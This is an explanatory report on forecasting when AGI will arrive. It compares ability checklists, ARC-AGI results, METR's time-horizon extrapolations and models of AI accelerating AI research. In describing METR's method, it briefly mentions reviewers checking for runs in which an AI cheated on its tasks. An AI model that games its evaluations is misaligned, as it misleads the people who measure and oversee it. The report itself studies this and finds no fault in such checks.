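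Adding physical work to the definition of AGI can only make the forecast date later or leave it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AI will match people at all mental work by 2035, and a 50 percent chance that, if it does, robots will be good enough by then. She then has a 30 percent chance for both by 2035, so including physical work moves her median date from before 2035 to after it, even though her software forecast is the same.

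The delay could be short if AI that can do all mental work also designs better robots and writes their control software. Factories would still need time to build the robots, and engineers would need time to test them in homes and workplaces. Forecasters don't seem to expect robotics to add decades of delay. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that require robotics.

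## Which software abilities are missing and how they are counted

If Carlsmith's best guess about the brain is right, GPT-4 fell short of AGI because of its software, not a lack of computing power. Some forecasters try to work out what is missing by listing the abilities of a human mind and scoring AI on each one. They then estimate when developers will close each gap.

### Ten abilities worth 10 percent each

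The best-known list of the abilities AGI needs comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Physical skills don't count. The ten abilities on the list follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists derived from over a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

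| Ability | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Year a straight line reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Never |
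| Vision | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 2029 |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57 percent. Each of these numbers is also a sum. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adapting to an unstated rule (1). GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, so it scored 7 out of 10.

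Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tasks include naming somebody the AI met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, which would put AGI in early 2029.

That date means very little. If we apply the same method to each ability separately, three never reach the full 10 points, because their scores didn't change. The overall line also includes 10 points gained in reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks and can't gain more. The other abilities together gained only 20 points, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take until October 2030. The date also depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that unequal weights could be reasonable.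 If storing memories were worth 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 and GPT-4 21, and the line would reach 100 in 2031.

A score for a newer model would help, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anybody can grade a newer model, since the definition is a collection of tasks that people judge by hand, though two graders could easily reach different totals. The straight line implies a score of about 74 percent for a model released in December 2026. A model that still can't store memories can't score more than 90 percent.

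### Dating each gap separately

Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, makes a more careful forecast from it in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He and Hiscott consider whether each gap requires ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

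They think ordinary work will close every gap except one. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8 to 70.8 percent in 15 months, and people average 88.9. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on a test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models gave them much less often. One company had therefore already solved much of this problem, which is good evidence that it is solvable. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text, so much of their apparent weakness in reasoning was probably weakness in visual perception.

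The exception is storing long-term memories, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later said that a newer batch of models had made him more confident in the forecast.

To score above 95, a model would need more than half the points for storing memories, even with full marks for everything else. Khoja's forecast is therefore largely a forecast of one breakthrough, and the steady improvement on other tests is little help in predicting when that will happen. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the same month that AGI was about a decade away.

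The threshold is also lower than many others because Hendrycks and colleagues measure basic mental abilities, not professional knowledge, so a model could score 100 percent and still be a poor tax lawyer. They warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Google DeepMind's list

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shane Legg, lists eight basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also lists two abilities that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

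They propose giving the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the people the AI beats on each ability, without adding up a total. A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anybody in it.

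This avoids the arbitrary weights but can't yet produce a date. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition lack good tests. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest for outside researchers to build the missing tests.

The two teams also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as "capability contortions", ways of using a strength to hide a weakness. A model that keeps notes in a file could therefore get credit for memory from Burnell's team but not from Hendrycks's.

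*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, identifies a strength and a weakness in the Hendrycks list. Psychologists settled the ten abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing the tests its model is good at. But the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions, which many sceptics consider the essence of intelligence.

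### The abilities most often called missing

**Learning after training.** Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in the models Khoja and Hiscott discuss, these then stay fixed. An employee can learn from a mistake and avoid it the next day, but a model with fixed weights can do so only if somebody puts a reminder in its input. Khoja and Hiscott call this gap the most uncertain. Sutton apparently thought it was still open in July 2026, when he founded Oak Lab to build an agent that learns as it runs. Dario Amodei was more optimistic in August 2025, and suggested that developers could update a model's weights during a conversation using ideas close to existing ones. Khoja's dates are the closest thing to a forecast for this ability, because his threshold depends on it.

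**Lasting memory.** *Position* (2026) calls explicit memory, which in people relies on the hippocampus, the cornerstone of AGI. Developers can partly supply it with a separate program that saves past conversations and retrieves relevant passages. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), such add-ons score between 68 and 85 percent on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions. But every answer in that test is a fact that someone stated in the conversation. An add-on could pass by finding the sentence in which a client said she had moved to Leeds, even if the model had learned nothing about how she makes decisions. A grader who allowed add-ons would probably give them some of the 10 points for lasting memory on the Hendrycks list.

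**Learning from a few examples.** The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with its ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1 percent at launch (Harvey, 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*). Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Critics objected to the scoring, which squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so a model that wins a game in ten times as many moves as a person gets only 1 percent for it.

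By November most of the gap had closed. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz, gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 95.8 percent on the older ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent in May 2025.

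These results remove some of the sceptics' evidence. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* relies partly on ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were low when it was written. It also calls the test a low bar that was never meant to identify an AGI, so a high score doesn't refute the rest of the argument. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the demands of the games to those of real-world tasks, but a model can win without remembering anything after the game ends. The foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4 when GPT-5.6 came out, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and ARC-AGI-3 nearly did so in eight months.

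**Judgment where feedback is slow.** 80,000 Hours thinks AI might get stuck on long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to verify, and remain a tool, though a much better one. Trial-and-error training needs a score for every attempt. A computer can score code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a company should have opened a factory.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists skills at which models are weaker than human experts, including novel research and leading a company. These two skills may differ more than they seem to. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was novel research, but mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it exists. METR has tried to test judgment where checking is harder, as the next section describes. The closest thing to a date for this kind of judgment is Altman's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would have to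 decide which experiments were worth months of computing.

**A model of the physical world.** Yann LeCun argues that AI may need fundamental advances before it can understand how objects behave. Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, also wants AI to have a more structured understanding of the world, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether they can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix this, mainly because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. Their case is weaker here than for spatial reasoning, where scores were already rising quickly. Robots still failed at most household tasks in figures Stanford HAI published in 2026, although clumsy hardware may be part of the reason. In March 2024, LeCun forecast that human-level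 AI would take at least ten years.

Some researchers go further and think an AI needs a body. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in a report that Rossi led, argues that written text leaves out the everyday knowledge people assume they share, and that watching videos doesn't teach a machine how to act (AAAI, 2025). In the same chapter, it concedes that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning cause and effect.

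### The survey behind "76 percent"

Sceptics often quote another finding from the AAAI report. In its survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. AAAI warns that self-selection may have biased the answers on embodied AI, and it may have biased the answers on AGI too.

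Respondents also weren't asked for a date. Somebody who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could answer "very unlikely", because the new method wouldn't count as scaling. Khoja could have given that answer, since he thinks AGI needs a breakthrough in memory. The result is evidence that researchers think something is missing, but it doesn't show how long they expect to wait for it.

On reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would have to be symbolic. Symbolic methods follow explicit rules, as a chess program or an equation solver does, while neural networks rely on patterns learned from data. It is hard to say whether this prediction is coming true, because a language model that writes and runs a program to check an answer uses both kinds, and there is no agreed way to measure what share of the techniques is symbolic.

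AAAI published these answers in March 2025, before GPT-5 and the large gains on ARC-AGI. If the respondents doubted that models like those of 2024 could learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles or prove important theorems, they were too pessimistic. But besides making models bigger, developers relied increasingly on trial-and-error training and gave models tools and more time to think. Whether that counts as scaling a current approach depends on how each respondent understood the phrase, so the progress since then weakens the view held by 76 percent of respondents but doesn't refute it.

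### Whether working parts make a working mind

A total score treats abilities as interchangeable, so that brilliance at mathematics makes up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tests how much GPT-5's score depends on this assumption. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

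M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1, and lower values of p give more weight to the weakest scores. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50 when p is 1, 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 when p is −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent, down from its total of 58 percent in the first version of the Hendrycks paper, and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, down from 27.

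The stricter score also has a problem, because it depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the human level. With GPT-5's published scores, this gives a geometric mean of about 15 percent. Using a hundredth of the human level would give 39 percent, and no existing memory test could distinguish a millionth of the human level from a hundredth. Fourati points out that 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on that test, which by the same reasoning would make it almost an AGI.

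His method does show what to expect if weak abilities hold back the rest. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 percent of the human level and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would go from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would jump from 15 to 54. Progress would look negligible for years and then come almost all at once, so a trend line drawn before the jump would give a date that is much too late.

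Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the view that the mind, like an engine, is limited by its weakest part. They warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. If they are right, AGI will arrive only when the last essential ability works.

There is also evidence that a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Models that read diagrams badly did much better once somebody described the diagrams in words. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of setup, with no change to the model. So combining existing parts better can sometimes achieve what seemed to require new research. It can also fail because many tasks use several abilities at once, which is why Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of complete jobs.

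How well a long input can substitute for lasting memory depends on the task. An AI accountant with no lasting memory might have an input that can hold a million words. If the job produces 20,000 words of emails, meetings and documents a day, the input will be full after 50 working days, which is long enough to complete an audit. But an accountant who has worked for the same client for ten years would have accumulated about 50 million words. The AI could keep summaries, but it would have to predict which details would matter years later. Long inputs are therefore a reasonable substitute for memory if a forecaster's threshold is a project of a few weeks. If the threshold is replacing experienced staff in every office job, AI will need either a much better way of choosing what to keep or the breakthrough that Khoja is waiting for.

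## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can finish

The AI evaluator METR measures progress in hours of human work, a natural unit that scores on a list of abilities lack. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The best models' horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, and forecasters extend that growth to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take people months or years.

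### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with about 170 tasks. METR later expanded the set to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals to complete each task as fast as they can, and usually gets about four attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average.
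2. It gives an AI the same instructions and runs it on each task six times. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated.
3. It fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent.

The curve is a logistic one, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out in full:

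ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable AI has a higher a, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = a ÷ b.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that in August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes. Those lengths are 2.45 doublings apart. Between the shorter and the longer, GPT-5's odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the log of the odds falls by ln 4, or 1.386. The fall per doubling, b, is therefore 1.386 ÷ 2.45, or 0.57, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.57), or about 0.57. On a task of 4 hours 34 minutes, twice the 50 percent horizon, GPT-5's chance of success would be 36 percent.

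The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. Among those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster.

Task length matters because AI agents seem to have more trouble carrying out many actions in sequence than with any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

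### From 27 hours to a working year

By spring 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what the test could reliably measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 it published results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls this about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

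If the doubling time stays constant, the date at which AI reaches a horizon H is:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(H ÷ present horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-year horizon takes 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that is 22 months, and AI would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2028. If each takes seven months, the average that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, that is 43 months, and AI would get there in mid 2030.

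| Horizon | Human hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 167 | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid 2028 |
| Working year | 2,000 | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid 2032 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.5 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

METR's own extrapolation in 2025 was that AI would be able to finish tasks that take a month in 2030. Even if task length grows at the slow rate, AI would now reach that point about two years earlier, because recent models are well above the old trend line.

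### Which horizon would count as AGI

Nobody has established which row of this table, if any, corresponds to AGI. A 40-year career is made up of many tasks, so that row isn't an obvious choice. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a 1,000-hour task.

Many jobs consist largely of short tasks in this sense. A tax adviser who spends five hours on each of 400 clients works 2,000 hours a year, but her longest task may be five hours. An architect who designs a building and sees it through to completion has a task that lasts years, because an early decision can cause trouble much later. An AGI that can do every mainly non-physical job would need the architect's horizon. A 27-hour horizon is already longer than the tax adviser's cases, but an AI with that horizon could still fail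 at her job if it lacked lasting memory.

METR deliberately leaves this kind of background knowledge out of its tasks, to be fair to both people and AI. It compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would need less time.

One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, but all of METR's tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might not need a manager. METR's measurements can't distinguish these possibilities because none of its tasks involve a conversation with a person.

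### Work that a program can't mark

The extrapolation is more useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive if progress on software carries over to other work. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor.

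A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both kinds of work improve at the same rate, screen-based work will trail software by about a year and a half to two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or three to four years at seven months. That delay is tolerable in a forecast of the 2030s, but the gap will keep widening if software improves faster.

AI may well be improving faster on METR's tasks than on other work, because a computer can score them, which makes work of that kind well suited to trial-and-error training. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have accelerated as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

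Kinniment and colleagues therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a test could mislead. METR's researchers scored the designs because no program can. They found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

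In a year, METR's rating of the models' evaluation designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. But a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not involved, welcomed the new tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

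These weak results are few, but they matter to an AGI forecast because most senior jobs, including AI research, involve judging what to work on. A model could have a one-year horizon for writing software to a specification and still be unable to decide which software a company should write.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, found a similar gap in how AI agents performed on work from the company's employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did better at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

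A 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the difference may come from whose time is used to measure the tasks. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them three hours could take one of METR's contractors much longer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from internal data published by OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the time horizon on real work, at an 80 percent success rate, is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He praises METR for working on the problem, but thinks extrapolations from its chart are badly misleading about both current AI and its future growth.

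Naam inferred the horizons he uses for comparison from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, not from METR's measurements, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. An 80 percent threshold is also hard to meet on real work if some assignments are impossible. If 15 percent of requests fail because a file is missing or the idea can't work, an AI has to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed at 80 percent overall.

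If both horizons grew at the same rate, even a 41-fold gap would delay reaching a given horizon by only about 19 months at METR's doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that the rates differ. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is little more than one doubling time, so this is weak evidence of a lasting difference, but a year or two of such data would be a better guide to when AGI will arrive than METR's chart.

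### Why 80 percent horizons are so much shorter

GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation, based on the mathematics of radioactive decay. If an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

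p = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

In this formula, h is the 50 percent horizon. The chance of success is 80 percent when the task length t is 0.32 × h, so a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent means 8.7 hours at 80 percent. For GPT-5, the formula gives an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. Constant risk explains much of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, but not all of it. The rest could come from tasks that are short for people but that a particular model can't do at all.

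Requiring an 80 percent success rate moves the dates later. If today's best models have the same ratio between their 50 and 80 percent horizons as GPT-5, their 80 percent horizon is about five hours. AI would then be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year, with 80 percent success, in mid 2029 at the faster rate and at the end of 2031 at the slower one.

Neither standard is high enough for some jobs. METR's author thinks that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because failures are damaging or hard to notice. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that number is nearly meaningless. To measure a 99 percent horizon properly, METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would score 98 percent, and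 METR would have to report the AI's 99 percent horizon as zero.

In response to demands for more reliability, METR says that time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability have grown at similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher levels. The two published trends support this less than they appear to, because METR derives both horizons from one curve with two adjustable parameters, and a METR author concedes that they aren't fully independent estimates.

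### How wide the error bars are

Estimates for any one model are very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

An error of this kind has little effect on a forecast. If the present horizon is really 13.5 hours or 54 hours, the forecast date for AI finishing tasks as long as a working year moves by one doubling time, which is either 3.6 or seven months. Choosing between those two doubling times moves the date by 21 months.

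The doubling time depends on the period measured and the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the set of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older tasks, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update is about 110 days, so it doesn't show that growth has sped up again since January.

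*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the measurements of how long tasks take people. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, even though someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Other plausible errors could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that affects short and long tasks equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

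An error that affects only long tasks would be worse. In January, METR had timed people on just five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. The best model's horizon was about one hour in March 2025, so if it rose to 27 hours in 20 months, it doubled every 4.2 months. If experts had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two and the short ones not at all, it would really have risen to 13.5 hours, doubling every 5.3 months. The horizon would reach a working year in January 2029 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. METR's author reports a colleague's similar worry that bad estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

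The choice of tasks can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth after its release in 2023 reflects how slowly difficulty rises up to 30 minutes. Because difficulty rises almost evenly above 30 minutes, this doesn't explain the growth since early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian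 don't dispute the exponential trend.

### Whether the trend will bend

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

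One argument that the trend will bend upward is based on the definition of AGI. A system that can do whatever people can do should succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so at some point each doubling would have to take less time than the one before. METR's author considers this a good argument. But it assumes that people can succeed at tasks of any length, and many human projects that last for years fail. An AI that failed equally often would match people even though its horizon was finite.

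AI could also shorten the doubling time by helping with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

Growth in the length of tasks AI can finish could slow for reasons METR's data don't capture. Training compute may grow more slowly after 2027. Developers may also run short of long tasks to train on, because a model needs many attempts at each one and somebody has to check the results.

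A small bend in the trend changes the dates for distant horizons much more than those for nearer ones. The dates below all assume that the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Working year | 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| The same time | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | Spring 2029 | Late 2032 |

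In the first row, the remaining doublings together take 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Forecasters can't tell from the data so far whether 10 percent is the right figure, or even whether the change is an increase or a decrease. METR's author notes that in one well-known forecasting model, varying this assumption alone moves the date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

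METR will also find it harder to detect a change in the trend as horizons grow. Four timed attempts at one 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours of professional work, and METR would need dozens of such tasks. If AI reaches a one-year horizon in 2028, the evidence will probably be experts' guesses about how long the work would have taken a person.

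## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

A time-horizon forecast extends a past trend, but the trend can change once AI helps develop AI. Better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI sooner. According to METR (2025), some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, but some people doubt the effect would be so dramatic.

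The best-known model of AI speeding up AI research is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead produce the group's regular updates.

### How the loop runs in the model

The model simulates the loop many times with different assumptions. In each simulation, four steps repeat:

1. The best AI's effective compute, which counts both training compute and software efficiency, determines how well it writes code and how good its research taste is.
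2. Better coding lets the company carry out experiments faster. Better taste lets it learn more from each one.
3. The experiments also need chips, so the amount of research depends on both labour and computing.
4. Research makes the software more efficient, though each gain takes more work than the last because ideas get harder to find. The next AI has more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

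Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does.

Taste in choosing experiments matters because chips are scarce. If AI lets engineers prepare ten times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, most of them wait in a queue, and faster coding makes the queue longer. Better taste helps the company run the most useful experiments first.

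The model estimates when AI will reach several milestones. The first is the automated coder, which can do all of a company's coding. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human's research taste, so a company would choose it over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. The milestone closest to AGI is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which at least matches the best experts at virtually all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project describes the model's conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

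### A date from three numbers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also published a version simple enough to work by hand. It dates the automated coder from the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A factor of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

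Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The speed-up is 3 after five months, 5 after 10, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20.

Other people would choose different inputs. METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The full model gives 32 for the target, which Lifland and his co-authors think is slightly too high.

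| Input changed | New value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present speed-up | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up | 1.7 | August 2028 |
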